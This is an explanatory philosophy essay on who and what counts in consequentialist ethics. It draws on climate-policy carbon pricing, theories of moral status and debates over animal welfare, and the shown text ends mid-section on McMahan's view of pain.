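# Who and what counts in consequentialist ethics: moral relevance as a condition for weighing outcomes

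## What must be settled before outcomes can be ranked

Consequentialism is the family of ethical theories that judge acts, rules or policies only by the value of their outcomes. Utilitarianism, its best-known member, ranks outcomes by their total welfare. A consequentialist principle cannot rank outcomes until someone has settled whose welfare to compare, and which of their interests to include. A relevance condition is a rule that settles which beings, interests or claims count at all in evaluating outcomes. Philosophers dispute whether such a rule must come before the principle or follows from it, but either way, changing the rule can reverse a ranking. Official figures from American climate regulation provide an example.

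### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

Under a 1993 executive order, US federal agencies estimate the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation and choose the alternative with the greatest net benefits, unless a statute requires something else. Many regulations change how much carbon dioxide the country emits, so agencies need a price for the harm done by each extra tonne. Economists call this price the social cost of carbon. To estimate it, they model how an extra tonne alters the climate over the next few centuries and how that change affects harvests, health, property and energy use. They convert these effects into dollars, then discount them to today's value by shrinking each future sum by a fixed percentage for every year of delay.

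The Department of Energy used the price this way in 2014, when it set efficiency standards for walk-in coolers and freezers. Its analysts multiplied the tonnes of emissions the standards would avoid each year by that year's price, discounted the results and counted the sum as a benefit of the rule.

Agencies began to do this regularly after 2008, when a federal appeals court sent back a fuel-economy rule because the regulators had put no price on carbon. The judges accepted that estimates varied, but wrote that the value "is certainly not zero". In 2009, the Obama administration convened a working group of agencies to agree on common figures, and the group counted damage anywhere in the world. President Trump disbanded it in 2017. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then used the same economic models to produce new figures that counted only damage to the United States. It was following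 the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's general instructions for regulatory analysis. Under those instructions, analysts should concentrate on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, and report any effects abroad separately.

*Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, presents the two counts together. All the figures are in 2018 dollars per metric ton, at a discount rate of 3 percent.

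| Year of emission | Damage worldwide | Domestic damage only |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 | $7 |
| 2030 | $60 | $8 |
| 2040 | $72 | $9 |
| 2050 | $82 | $11 |

Suppose that a rule would have cost industry $20 for every tonne of emissions it avoided in 2020. The rule has a net benefit of $30 a tonne if harms worldwide are counted, but a net loss of $13 a tonne if only domestic harms are counted. An official who always picks the option with the greatest net benefit would issue the rule in the first case and drop it in the second, even though the climate science and the principle are the same.

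President Biden re-established the working group in 2021, and it went back to counting damages worldwide. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) gives $51 a tonne for 2020 emissions at a 3 percent discount rate, which is the group's earlier estimate in 2020 dollars. In 2023 the budget office revised Circular A-4 to recommend worldwide figures, and EPA published much higher estimates, from $140 to $380 for a tonne emitted in 2030, depending on the discount rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces these reversals to January 2025, when President Trump disbanded the group again and withdrew its estimates.

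The guidance that followed goes further than a return to the domestic count. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, Jeffrey Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, tells agencies that the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate. Agencies are to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their statutes plainly require, and to consider only domestic effects unless they must analyse effects abroad. Even where appeals-court rulings oblige them to quantify emissions, they should not put a dollar value on the harm. Clark expects that they will need to do so on "few to none" occasions.

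His memorandum dates from May 2025 and still appears to be the governing guidance in 2026, but it is less clear what agencies do under it. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reported that EPA put no dollar value on climate damage when it proposed to repeal limits on power plants. According to Grist's 2026 article *How the Trump administration's climate math doesn't add up*, the agency has abandoned the social cost of carbon. But the Niskanen Center's *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis* describes EPA's final analysis of its 2026 repeal of vehicle standards as including added climate damage in all four scenarios. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and it would be rash to conclude that EPA now puts no price on climate harm anywhere.

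### Listing, measuring and combining

Anyone who ranks outcomes by welfare has to list the individuals who count, measure how each of them fares, and combine the measurements into one verdict. The table above isolates the first step, since its two columns use the same models and discount rate and differ only in whether people outside the United States are on the list.

These estimates use dollars as a proxy for welfare, and the Interagency Working Group acknowledged that the models behind them omit important physical, ecological and economic effects. It judged that its figures probably understate the damage, partly for this reason. Even when a person is counted, then, the models can miss some of their losses.

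The simplest way to combine gains and losses is to add their dollar values, so a $100 loss counts the same for a household living on $1,000 a year as for one living on $100,000. Distributional weighting gives the poorer household's loss more importance. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the 2023 revision of the circular recommended such weights, but in 2025 the new administration rescinded the revision and reinstated the 2003 version (Kenkel 2025). These weights matter more when people worldwide are counted, because some are far poorer than almost anyone in the home country.

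Discounting is also part of how losses are combined, because it sets how much losses at different dates add to the total. At 3 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5.20 today. At 7 percent it counts as about 12 cents. For a 2019 rule on power plants, EPA counted only domestic damage and estimated it at $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide at 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent. People alive a century from now are counted at either rate, but at 7 percent their losses have little effect on the total.

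An invented case shows how the three steps interact. Ana, Ben and Cal would have welfare levels of 9, 9 and 1 under policy A, and 6, 6 and 5 under policy B.

- Adding the levels favours A, by 19 to 17.
- Adding their square roots, which is one way of giving extra importance to those who are badly off, favours B: 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 for A, against about 2.45 + 2.45 + 2.24 = 7.14 for B.
- If a better measurement puts Cal's level under A at 4 instead of 1, the square-root rule swings back to A, by 8 to 7.14.
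- If Cal is not on the list, A wins under both rules, by 18 to 12 or by 6 to about 4.9.

The last line shows that the square-root rule, which is meant to protect people in Cal's position, cannot help him once someone has left him off the list. The same is true of any other combining rule, however generous.

Keeping the steps apart also makes it easier to see why a given effect is excluded. Clark's preference for domestic effects is a decision about which effects to list. His instruction not to price the harm rests instead on his doubt that anyone can say how far emissions are changing the climate, how economies and populations will grow, or which discount rate is right. These doubts concern measuring and combining, and they apply to flooding in Miami as much as in Dhaka. Yet leaving the harm out of a sum gives the same total as counting it as zero, for residents and foreigners alike.

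A consequentialist may or may not accept three commitments at these steps. The first is welfarism, the view that the value of an outcome depends only on how well off individuals are in it. If a plant species dies out and no one is ever worse off for it, a welfarist sees no loss, but a consequentialist who thinks that species are valuable in themselves does. The carbon figures are closer to welfarism, since they include ecosystems for the services these provide.

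Aggregation means combining several individuals' welfare or claims into one overall judgment. The most familiar method is adding, and another is adding with weights. A rule that ranked policies solely by how the worst-off person fares would hardly aggregate, but it would still depend only on outcomes.

A claim is an individual's moral call to be helped or spared. It is stronger when the individual has more at stake and is worse off. Someone about to lose her only house, for example, has a stronger claim on the rescue services than a neighbour whose garden is flooded. Cost-benefit analysis has no separate place for claims, because it adds up losses in dollars, and a thousand small losses can total the same as one large one.

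### Moral status and standing

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering on its own account, whatever the consequences for anyone else. For a utilitarian, having moral status means having one's interests included in the calculation of which act is best. Many non-utilitarians think inclusion may not be enough, because a being with moral status gives others reasons that come before the calculation and may conflict with it. In their view, anyone who ignores those reasons without justification wrongs that being.

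Having a stronger reason to help one being than another does not by itself show that the two differ in moral status. Some philosophers think that death is a much smaller loss for a rabbit than for an ordinary adult human. They can hold that the two have the same moral status and that one should still save the human first, because the human has more to lose. Moral weight, which is how much a being's welfare counts compared with that of a typical human, is a separate matter.

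Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Being able to register and respond to things is not enough, since a thermostat can do that. Sentience is a leading candidate for what gives a being moral status. But people have also asked whether trees, species, ecosystems and even mountains have moral status, though none of these feels anything as far as anyone knows.

Standing, unlike moral status, is relative to a decision procedure. An individual has standing in a procedure if it takes that individual's welfare or judgments into account. The domestic carbon count gives people abroad no standing. An official could still apply it while believing that foreigners matter as much as anyone, if she thinks her agency's task is to serve residents. Whether a government may limit its concern in this way is a separate moral question from whether foreigners have moral status.

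A policy analysis can also count harm to foreigners without assuming that they matter as much as citizens. The Interagency Working Group's main argument in 2021 for counting climate damage worldwide was that damage abroad can affect US citizens and residents through their property overseas, trade and tourism, and political instability and migration. The group added that American cuts in emissions may affect what other countries do, and that Americans benefit when those countries cut theirs.

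On one reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Immanuel Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it might lead people to mistreat other humans. Such reasons can be good reasons to treat a being well, but they do not establish that it has moral status, because they are for the sake of someone else.

Spillovers justify adding to the domestic figure only the part of the foreign damage that eventually affects Americans, which may be far less than the whole. Counting the full worldwide total requires a further premise. Reciprocity could supply it, if other governments counted damage to Americans because Washington counted damage to their people, but the Congressional Research Service notes that critics doubt the reciprocity would be complete. Anyone who thinks that the Bangladeshi farmer matters for her own sake, and that the government should act on this, can justify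 the full total without appealing to spillovers or reciprocity.

Moral status is also distinct from moral agency. A moral agent is a being that can be held to moral requirements, and a moral patient is a being with moral status, to whom something may be owed. Most adults are both. An infant is only a patient, since it can be wronged but can't sensibly be blamed for biting someone. Most people think infants have the highest moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the commonsense view and reports that no existing theory has fully explained it without giving the same status to most animals. Only agents can follow a consequentialist principle, but to apply it they need to know which beings are patients. A being's inability to reason about morality or return a favour does not on its own settle whether it is a patient.

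### Grounds for leaving someone out

Where a person lives, the reason used in the carbon case, is one of several reasons people have given for excluding a being, a claim or an interest. Some people leave out a hen or a computer program because they think that kind of being has no feelings that matter. Someone may accept that everyone in a conflict has moral status and still set some claims aside as too weak, such as a headache when another person's life is at stake. Some would exclude a desire because of its content, so that a sadist's enjoyment of another's pain adds nothing to the value of an outcome. On some views, a child whom a couple may never conceive is no one at all, and so has no welfare to promote. When an automated car must put one person or another in danger, some would rule out considering personal features such as age or sex, or would treat people who had no part in creating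 the risk differently from those who did.

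## Whether the list of those who count comes before the principle

A consequentialist could treat exclusions like these as moral premises that she has to settle before she can rank outcomes. Or she could expect a properly stated principle to determine who is excluded. A comparison with egoism supports the first view.

### Egoism, utilitarianism and whose welfare

Ethical egoism is the view that each person ought to do whatever is best for themselves. An egoist judges by outcomes, just as a utilitarian does. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Cal, if Cal is an egoist, he prefers policy B, which gives him a welfare level of 5 instead of 1. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's levels prefers policy A, where Ana and Ben do much better. The two can agree on all the facts, on what welfare is, and that only outcomes matter, and still disagree because they count different people. Judging by outcomes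 therefore requires a further premise about whose welfare counts.

One objection is that egoism isn't a consequentialist theory. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler (1982) reserves the name for theories that rank overall states of affairs impersonally, so that the ranking doesn't vary from person to person, and then require everyone to produce the best available state. Cal's egoism ranks B first and Ana's ranks A first, so egoism fails this test and the argument seems unable to use it as an example.

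The example is easily replaced by the principle that everyone, Ana and Ben included, ought to do whatever is best for Cal. This principle puts B first no matter who applies it, yet it leaves out Ana and Ben. Scheffler also says that the ranking reflects an impartial standpoint, and most people would deny that a principle concerned only with Cal is impartial. But they would be relying on a view about who deserves equal concern, which is the premise that the comparison with egoism showed to be missing. An official who counts only harm to US residents, for example, may still be impartial among those hundreds of millions of people.

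Banning proper names from moral principles also does little to settle who counts. In *Information and invariance in normative choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1986) traces to Kant the demand that people make similar judgments in similar circumstances. A principle that singles out Cal by name violates this demand, since someone exactly like Cal with a different name would get nothing. "Count only people over six feet tall" need not violate it. As Sen points out, the demand has force only once someone has said which similarities are relevant. The height rule treats like cases alike if height is relevant, but we can't tell from consistency alone whether it is.

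A utilitarian can grant all this and still deny that she needs a separate rule about who counts. Her theory holds that welfare is good, whoever has it, so she can add up all the welfare there is without first listing who counts. Stones have no welfare, so they add nothing to the total. Anyone who wants to ignore a loss to Ben must give her a reason, because Ben's loss is a loss of the same good as Cal's.

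In *Moral Status*, a chapter of a book on bioethics, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) reach a similar view of who counts, although they also believe in rights that limit the pursuit of the greater good. They argue that only beings with interests can have moral status and that only sentient beings have interests. They see no compelling reason to deny that any being's interests matter. The suffering an act would cause seems to them a reason against it, whoever would suffer.

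This is a good reply, but "whoever has it" is a moral claim, and the egoist rejects it. The utilitarian has shown that she can include the claim in her account of what is good, so she needs no separate test for who counts. She hasn't derived it from the idea of judging by outcomes alone. She also needs an account of what welfare is. DeGrazia and Millum suggest that people who ascribe moral status to plants do so because they believe all living things have interests. They themselves think a being has interests only if things can go better or worse from its own point of view, which requires consciousness. Two utilitarians who disagree about this could reach different totals of welfare for the same forest, even if neither had drawn up a list of who counts.

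### Adding beings at level zero

The utilitarian's reply also relies on addition, in which a zero makes no difference. It can make a difference under other ways of combining welfare. In a new case, outcome A contains 10 people at welfare level 8, and outcome B contains 12 people at level 7. Both outcomes then gain 100 more beings at level zero.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 | 84 |
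| Average | 8 | 7 |
| Total with 100 more at zero | 80 | 84 |
| Average with 100 more at zero | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The total favours B throughout. The average favours A when there are fewer than 30 newcomers and B when there are more, although the newcomers add no welfare and fare the same in both outcomes. With *n* newcomers, the averages are 80/(10 + *n*) for A and 84/(12 + *n*) for B, and both equal 2 at *n* = 30. B's total is slightly larger but is shared among two more people. Those two lower the average noticeably in a group of 12, but in a group of 112 they lower it so little that B's larger total more than makes up for it.

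Anyone who ranks outcomes by average welfare therefore has to know whether the hundred belong in the average. Suppose they are people on a remote island whose lives contain exactly as much good as bad. Their welfare level is zero, and they belong in the average just as a pupil who scored zero belongs in the class average. Now suppose they are stones. A stone has no welfare level, so entering a zero for it would be like entering a zero for a child who never enrolled. Whether something has zero welfare or no welfare level at all can change the average but not the total.

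The same problem arises for a rule that ranks outcomes by the level of whoever is worst off. Without the islanders, A ranks above B because its worst-off person is at 8 rather than 7, but including the islanders makes the two outcomes tie at zero. If someone counted the stones by mistake, almost any two outcomes would rank as equally good, provided nobody's life fell below zero.

A natural answer for an average utilitarian is to divide total welfare by the number of beings that have welfare. The list then depends on a fact about each being and requires no separate moral judgment about islanders or stones. But this is a rule about who enters the evaluation, and a total utilitarian could do without it. The rule is also all-or-nothing, because a creature with the faintest capacity for pleasure adds as much to the divisor as a person does.

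Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe a similar jump in a different setting. Someone might hold that a thing matters only if it gives somebody at least a little utility, but deny that the amount of utility measures how much it matters. Utility is then an "admission condition". On such a view, a thing could be highly valuable as long as someone gained the tiniest utility from it, but worthless once that utility fell to zero.

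A critic of averaging can ask why the islanders should affect the choice at all, since neither outcome makes any difference to them. The economist Marc Fleurbaey lists information about such "unconcerned" groups among the kinds that a social ranking may use or exclude. Economists call the condition that excludes it separability. Adding satisfies separability and averaging does not, so anyone who finds the condition plausible has a reason to prefer adding. The total utilitarian can therefore leave the islanders out of her sums on principle, but that principle is itself a view about which facts a ranking may ignore.

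### Principles as rules that exclude information

Sen made this idea the centre of a general method. In social welfare analysis, economists set conditions that any acceptable ranking must meet, and Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats each condition as a ban on some type of information. Each ban requires invariance, meaning that if two situations differ only in facts of the banned type, the verdict on both must be the same.

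Sen and Williams apply the method to utilitarianism, which they divide into three parts. Welfarism reduces everything about the *n* people in an outcome to *n* numbers, one for each person's utility. Sum-ranking, their name for simple addition, combines those numbers into a total that doesn't show who has what or how unequal the levels are. Consequentialism extends these limits from outcomes to acts, rules and institutions.

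Suppose Ana and Ben each have a level of 5 in two outcomes. In one, Ana chose her occupation, and in the other, someone forced her into a different one that she finds equally satisfying. A welfarist must call these outcomes equally good. If Ana and Cal swapped their levels of 9 and 1 under policy A, the total would stay the same, so a utilitarian would have no preference between the two arrangements. Sen and Williams complain that in utilitarianism people count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in an analysis of a country's petrol consumption.

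Leaving someone off the list also excludes information about what happens to them. If the US counts only domestic climate damage, a flood in Dhaka could become ten times worse without changing the price of carbon, unless the added harm also affected US residents. An official who is comfortable with the phrase "domestic effects only" may be less comfortable with this implication.

The choice between a list that comes before the principle and one that results from it looks less stark because a fully stated principle already contains its list. Sen observes that people seldom state informational constraints outright, since the way they formulate a principle usually entails them. But the three parts of utilitarianism do not specify who the *n* people are, so they do not fully state the principle. People debating a national budget may all take the answer for granted, but in debates about wild animals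 or distant generations it is often the main thing in dispute.

Utilitarians can defend their narrow view of people. They may say that forcing Ana into an occupation matters because of the resentment and lost opportunities it brings, and that her welfare level captures everything important once it includes these. Sen and Williams accept that choices and attachments usually affect utility, but object that this effect may be a poor guide to how much they matter. Someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, so going without it would barely reduce the sum of her satisfied desires. The utilitarian can answer with a richer account of welfare, in which freedom is good for a person whether or not she wants it. But a utilitarian who keeps broadening "utility" in this way will eventually have little in common with earlier utilitarians beyond the name.

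Sen's method can't show which exclusions are right. Every principle ignores something, and a rule that ignores people's eye colour has the same logical form as one that ignores foreigners. The method does let people state an exclusion plainly enough to argue about it. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures of 1984, Sen argued for excluding less. He thought that moral evaluation should consider people as agents with aims as well as possessors of well-being, and that neither perspective could be reduced to the other.

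### Choosing the list by its consequences

A thoroughgoing consequentialist might propose adopting whichever list of those who count leads to the best outcomes. For example, a town council whose projects affect a village downstream could rank them by the welfare of townspeople alone, or include the villagers. To choose between these two lists, she would compare the changes in welfare that would follow from using each.

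| List the council uses | Change for the town | Change for the village | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople only | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| Townspeople and villagers | +4 | 0 | +4 |

The narrow list scores better, by 10 to 4, if the council looks only at what happens to townspeople, but the wide list scores better, by 4 to −5, if it looks at everyone. Each list scores higher when the council uses it to judge the results. To choose between them, the council would have to decide whether the villagers count, which is what it had hoped to learn from the exercise. The designers of an AI system that learns from people's judgments face a similar problem, since they can't use the system to decide whose judgments it should learn from until they have trained it on somebody's judgments.

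The circularity does no harm when the different lists support the same choice. Suppose the angry villagers blocked the town's trade road, reducing the townspeople's gain under the narrow list from 10 to 2. Even someone who cared only about the townspeople would then want the council to include the villagers. The reciprocity argument for counting climate damage worldwide works the same way. But if the villagers lost the power to retaliate, a council with no other reason to include them would exclude them again.

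Philosophers have offered several reasons of this kind for treating a being as if it had a certain moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects some that concern full moral status, the highest degree. These are reasons to treat humans such as newborns or people with severe cognitive impairments as if they had full moral status, even if they lack it.

- It might still be wise to treat every human as having it. "Being human" is a simple test that is hard to misread, and a test based on mental capacities could lead people to exclude vulnerable humans who do have full status.
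- Permitting infanticide would deprive would-be adoptive parents of children.
- Infants whom adults treat without tenderness may grow up to mistreat others.
- Anyone might become cognitively impaired one day, and would then be glad of the rule.

These reasons, like Kant's reason for opposing cruelty to animals, are all for the sake of others, so they give the infant or the impaired person no moral status.

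One can test for the difference by removing the side effects. DeGrazia and Millum imagine someone beating a bird to death. Nobody owns the bird and no other person will ever find out, so the beating damages no one's property and offends no one's feelings. They think the beating is still plainly wrong, and that only the bird's moral status adequately explains why. Someone who opposed cruelty to animals purely for the sake of humans could object only that the habit might later make the killer dangerous to people, and that objection would no longer apply if the killer were about to die.

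A consequentialist can rescue part of her proposal by separating the list she uses to judge outcomes from the list people use to make everyday decisions. Utilitarians have long made a similar distinction. Indirect utilitarians justify rules or dispositions by their outcomes, even when the rules never mention utility. In the same way, it might be best for everyone in the world if each health ministry considered only its own residents. Consequences can determine the everyday list, as long as someone has already settled the list for judging outcomes.

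To avoid the circle there too, she might start with the widest possible list and rely on the fact that beings without welfare add nothing. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Jeff Sebo (2022) argues that people should give at least some consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and some AI systems, and that this would have revisionary implications for many moral theories. Including beings that certainly have no welfare doesn't change a total utilitarian's calculation, but including beings that might have some can change it greatly. If each of a quintillion beings had a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a thousandth of a unit of welfare, the expected gain would be a billion units. The egoist, or the official who serves only residents, would still ask why everyone should begin with the widest list.

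Perhaps the best answer to the circularity argument is that justification has to end somewhere in every moral theory. Seth Lazar, in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, says that questions about the basis and implications of moral status are very close to moral bedrock, so there is little deeper to appeal to. He suggests testing an account of status by whether it fits and explains considered judgments about particular cases without needless complexity. A utilitarian could defend her list of who counts in judging outcomes this way without arguing in a circle, but she would have to give up choosing the list by its consequences alone.

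### Reasons that come before the sum

Many non-consequentialists think that moral status does much more than include a being's welfare in a calculation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, full moral status brings a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it. One may not kill someone with this status to save another such person, or even several. A killer's enjoyment is no reason in favour of the act, whereas on a simple utilitarian view it is a small benefit outweighed by the victim's loss. The presumption can be overridden when very many lives are at stake, but even then there is reason to regret what one has done.

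Lazar combines a utilitarian idea with a Kantian one. The first is that a person's well-being can affect what others may or must do. The second is that she also matters unconditionally, so her influence on what anyone ought to do isn't limited to how much she stands to gain or lose. Without the second idea, he writes, she would be no more than "a cell in a spreadsheet", important only for what she adds to the total.

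Lazar concludes from this that people may do less than the best. Suppose that Ana could give up 10 units of welfare so that Ben gained 11. Lazar argues that if morality always required such sacrifices of her, it would treat her only as a place where welfare occurs. She may therefore refuse, at least within limits. She may also sacrifice herself even when this makes things worse overall. One of his examples is a man in the desert who gives his companion their last water, although he is more dehydrated and needs it more.

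DeGrazia and Millum reach a layered view by a different argument. On their account, comparable interests of all sentient beings count equally, and one may sacrifice some interests for greater ones unless rights forbid it. Persons have such rights because they understand themselves as living through a life story. Sentient beings with less awareness of themselves over time have rights that are easier to override, and those with no self-awareness have, roughly speaking, none. If this is correct, a consequentialist who asks "who counts?" is combining two questions, whose welfare goes into the sum and who has rights against being sacrificed to increase it, and more beings qualify under the first than under the second.

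A utilitarian can reply that she owes it to each being to give its interests their due weight, and that she wrongs it if she doesn't, so her opponents aren't the only ones who can speak of wronging someone. She can also point out that well-being is always someone's well-being. Lazar himself accepts that someone could matter for her own sake and still matter only as far as her well-being is at stake. The remaining dispute is over whether a person has any importance beyond her well-being, which a list of those who count can't settle.

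The ban on killing one person to save several is harder to defend than it seems. Suppose five murders will take place unless Ana commits one. If murder is so terrible because of the victims' moral status, five murders seem worse than one, and a rule forbidding her to act seems to work against the concern behind it. Scheffler found it surprisingly difficult to justify such restrictions persuasively, but thought a permission to do less than the best was much easier to explain. Lazar's argument is for permissions of this sort, so Scheffler's puzzle about restrictions doesn't count against it.

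Both sides in these disagreements settle a being's moral status before any conflict arises. Those who judge relevance by comparing the claims in each conflict leave part of the decision about what counts until that conflict arises. They might, for example, count a headache against another headache but not against a life.

### Doing without the concept of moral status

Some philosophers think this debate would be clearer without the term "moral status". In *The Status of Moral Status*, Benjamin Sachs (2011) considers three ways of understanding it. A being's moral status might be nothing over and above other facts about it, it might be a further fact, or people who talk of moral status might be expressing an attitude rather than describing anything. Sachs concludes that, on any of these readings, other words would convey the same thing more clearly. For example, "Dogs have moral status" leaves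 open whether one may kill a dog painlessly, keep it in a kennel or test a drug on it. "Don't hurt a dog for fun, because of what it does to the dog" is much more informative.

Oscar Horta (2017), in *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned*, argues that the concept is flawed under each of its usual definitions. If moral status refers to an interest in living or a capacity for well-being, he considers it an arbitrary and irrelevant criterion. If it means only that a being deserves consideration, in a sense compatible with giving equal interests equal weight, he considers it trivial and confusing.

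The remaining use is to justify giving some beings' interests more weight than equally strong interests of others, usually because of their superior cognitive capacities. Horta finds the implications implausible. If those capacities were valuable enough to raise someone's status, exercising them ought to take priority over well-being. The idea also allows for what he calls "status monsters", beings so far above humans in the relevant capacities that their interests would outweigh those of everyone else put together.

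In defence of the concept of moral status, Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, cite DeGrazia's view that it is a convenient shorthand. On his definition, to say that a dog has moral status is to say that moral agents have obligations regarding the dog, that the dog has interests, and that the obligations are based at least partly on those interests. Clarke and Savulescu add that the concept can help to explain how a being's moral properties relate to its other properties, such as its mental capacities. The shorthand defence seems safer, because "We have obligations to the dog because it can suffer" already links a capacity to an obligation without mentioning status.

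One could also resist the argument about status monsters by holding that moral status rises with a being's capacities but levels off once the being is a person, so that greater intelligence could not raise its status further. Critics of such thresholds say it is arbitrary to draw a line between two beings that differ only slightly. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* replies that crossing a threshold changes a being's moral status moderately, not radically. Clarke and Savulescu, however, think it possible that some beings could have a higher moral status than ordinary adult humans, even if people find such beings hard to imagine.

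Even if Sachs and Horta are right to drop the term "moral status", consequentialists still have to decide who counts. Anyone who adopts equal consideration of interests has decided that every being with interests counts. An average utilitarian who never uses the term must still decide whether to divide 80 by 10 or by 110.

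## A hen and a computer program: beings whose sentience is uncertain

Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, thought that whether animals count morally depends on whether they can suffer, not on whether they can reason or talk. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he observed that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational and more sociable than a month-old baby. Anyone who excluded animals from moral concern because they cannot reason or talk would have to exclude the baby too. By Bentham's standard, a hen counts if she can suffer, even though she can't keep a promise, explain what she wants or reason about what she owes to anyone.

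Peter Singer argues in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things, and that any being that can has at least an interest in not suffering. Kicking a stone along the road does not harm it, because nothing we do could make the stone better or worse off. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked, because a kick would hurt. Singer thinks that ignoring a being's interest in not suffering because of its species is no better than ignoring a person's because of their race or sex.

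Singer also defends equal consideration of interests, the principle that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. It doesn't require people to treat everyone the same way. A slap that makes a baby cry may barely bother a horse, but some harder blow would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby. Singer thinks that blow would be just as bad as the slap, other things being equal.

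On this view, sentience is the condition for moral relevance, and equal consideration determines how much a sentient being's interests count. Someone can accept that the hen's pain counts but deny that it counts as much as the same pain in a person.

### Why a person's death can count for more

Suppose a barn is on fire and a rescuer has time to save either a farmhand or a hen, but not both. Equal consideration does not require her to give the two rescues equal priority, because the farmhand, like the human in the earlier comparison with a rabbit, has more to lose. DeGrazia and Millum, who defend the principle in *Moral Status*, point out that a cognitively simple animal may have an interest in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, but in little else. A person ordinarily shares these interests and also stands to lose her relationships, her unfinished projects and the chance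 to live by her own values. They conclude that saving the person's life would normally have a much higher priority.

In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan (2021) explains why the same injury can also harm a person more than a simpler animal. Severe pain can stop a person from working, thinking or enjoying company, whereas a simpler animal has fewer such things to miss. Childhood abuse can spoil decades of a person's life. A person's understanding of her pain can also make it worse, if she takes it for a sign of cancer, or easier to bear, if she knows it will stop within the hour. A utilitarian can count these further harms without giving up equal consideration.

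A person can have less to lose than an animal. McMahan compares a cow that would live contentedly for another ten years with a person who would live less contentedly for another week. He suspects that most people think it worse to kill the person without her consent. A utilitarian who compares only what the two would lose has to say that the cow's death is worse. DeGrazia and Millum can appeal to the person's rights. The utilitarian can appeal to side effects, such as the fear such killings would cause, but without them she must either accept that the cow's death is worse or hold that the person counts for more.

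### Kagan's hierarchy

Shelly Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, argues that people count for more than animals. He calls the view that everyone who counts has the same moral status "unitarianism", and his own view "hierarchy". The features that make a being matter come in degrees, he argues, so some beings have more of them than others, or have them in more developed forms. Unless there is a special reason to think otherwise, beings with more of these features should count for more. He concludes that people have a higher status than hens, and that some animals have a higher status than others.

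Kagan evaluates outcomes by multiplying each being's welfare by its status. If a person's status is 1 and an animal's is a half, suffering of −10 makes the outcome worse by 10 when the person undergoes it, but only by 5 when the animal does. A unitarian would say that the outcome is worse by 10 in both cases.

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, the book that his essay summarises, Kagan also argues from the fair distribution of welfare. Under the square-root rule from the example of Ana, Ben and Cal, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Suppose a hen's life is at level 1 and a person's at level 81. Raising either the hen to 4 or the person to 100 adds 1 to the sum of square roots, so the rule treats a gain of 3 for the hen as equal to a gain of 19 for the person, even if level 1 is already a good life for a hen. Kagan finds results like this implausible and avoids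 them by giving the hen a lower status. A unitarian could instead give up the square-root rule or accept that hens have a very strong claim to help.

Kagan admits that hierarchy has awkward implications. It allows for beings with a higher status than ours, the "status monsters" to which Horta objected, though Kagan finds this humbling rather than unacceptable. It also gives humans with very severe cognitive impairments a lower status than other people. He would raise their status somewhat because they could have been persons, but not to the level of other people. Even ordinary adults differ in mental capacities, so their status might differ slightly. Kagan thinks that people can justifiably ignore differences this small. He also considers whether morality recognises only a handful of levels, because people could not apply a finer scale. He does not mean any of this to excuse how people treat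 animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

Critics charge that Kagan's multiplier counts differences in capacities twice. Suppose that saving a person's life preserves 20 units of welfare and saving a hen's preserves 5, because the person has richer capacities. The person's life already counts four times as much. If the hen's simpler capacities also give her a quarter of the person's status, her 5 units count as 1.25, and the person's life counts sixteen times as much.

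Kagan's account of status suggests a reply to the charge of double counting. He bases status partly on agency, which includes the ability to form plans and act on them. That ability is separate from how much a broken leg hurts. If the hen and the person are in equal pain, the figures for their pain don't reflect the person's agency, so a multiplier based on agency counts it only once. But Kagan also bases status partly on the capacity for welfare, and there the charge is harder to answer. And even if agency hasn't already been counted, it doesn't follow that it should affect how much pain matters. McMahan quotes DeGrazia's earlier question of how someone's intelligence or sensitivity could be relevant to that.

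### Pain without a past or future

McMahan accepts that some beings have a higher moral status than others and that this makes killing them worse, but he is less sure that it makes hurting them worse. To find out, he imagines a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires, hopes or intentions. He calls it an "unconnected individual" because nothing in its mind connects it to its own past or future. He thinks nothing important would change if it vanished and an exact duplicate had the same pleasant experiences in its place. He also thinks its pain is bad and that people have a reason to stop it, but that the creature is little more than the place where the pain occurs.

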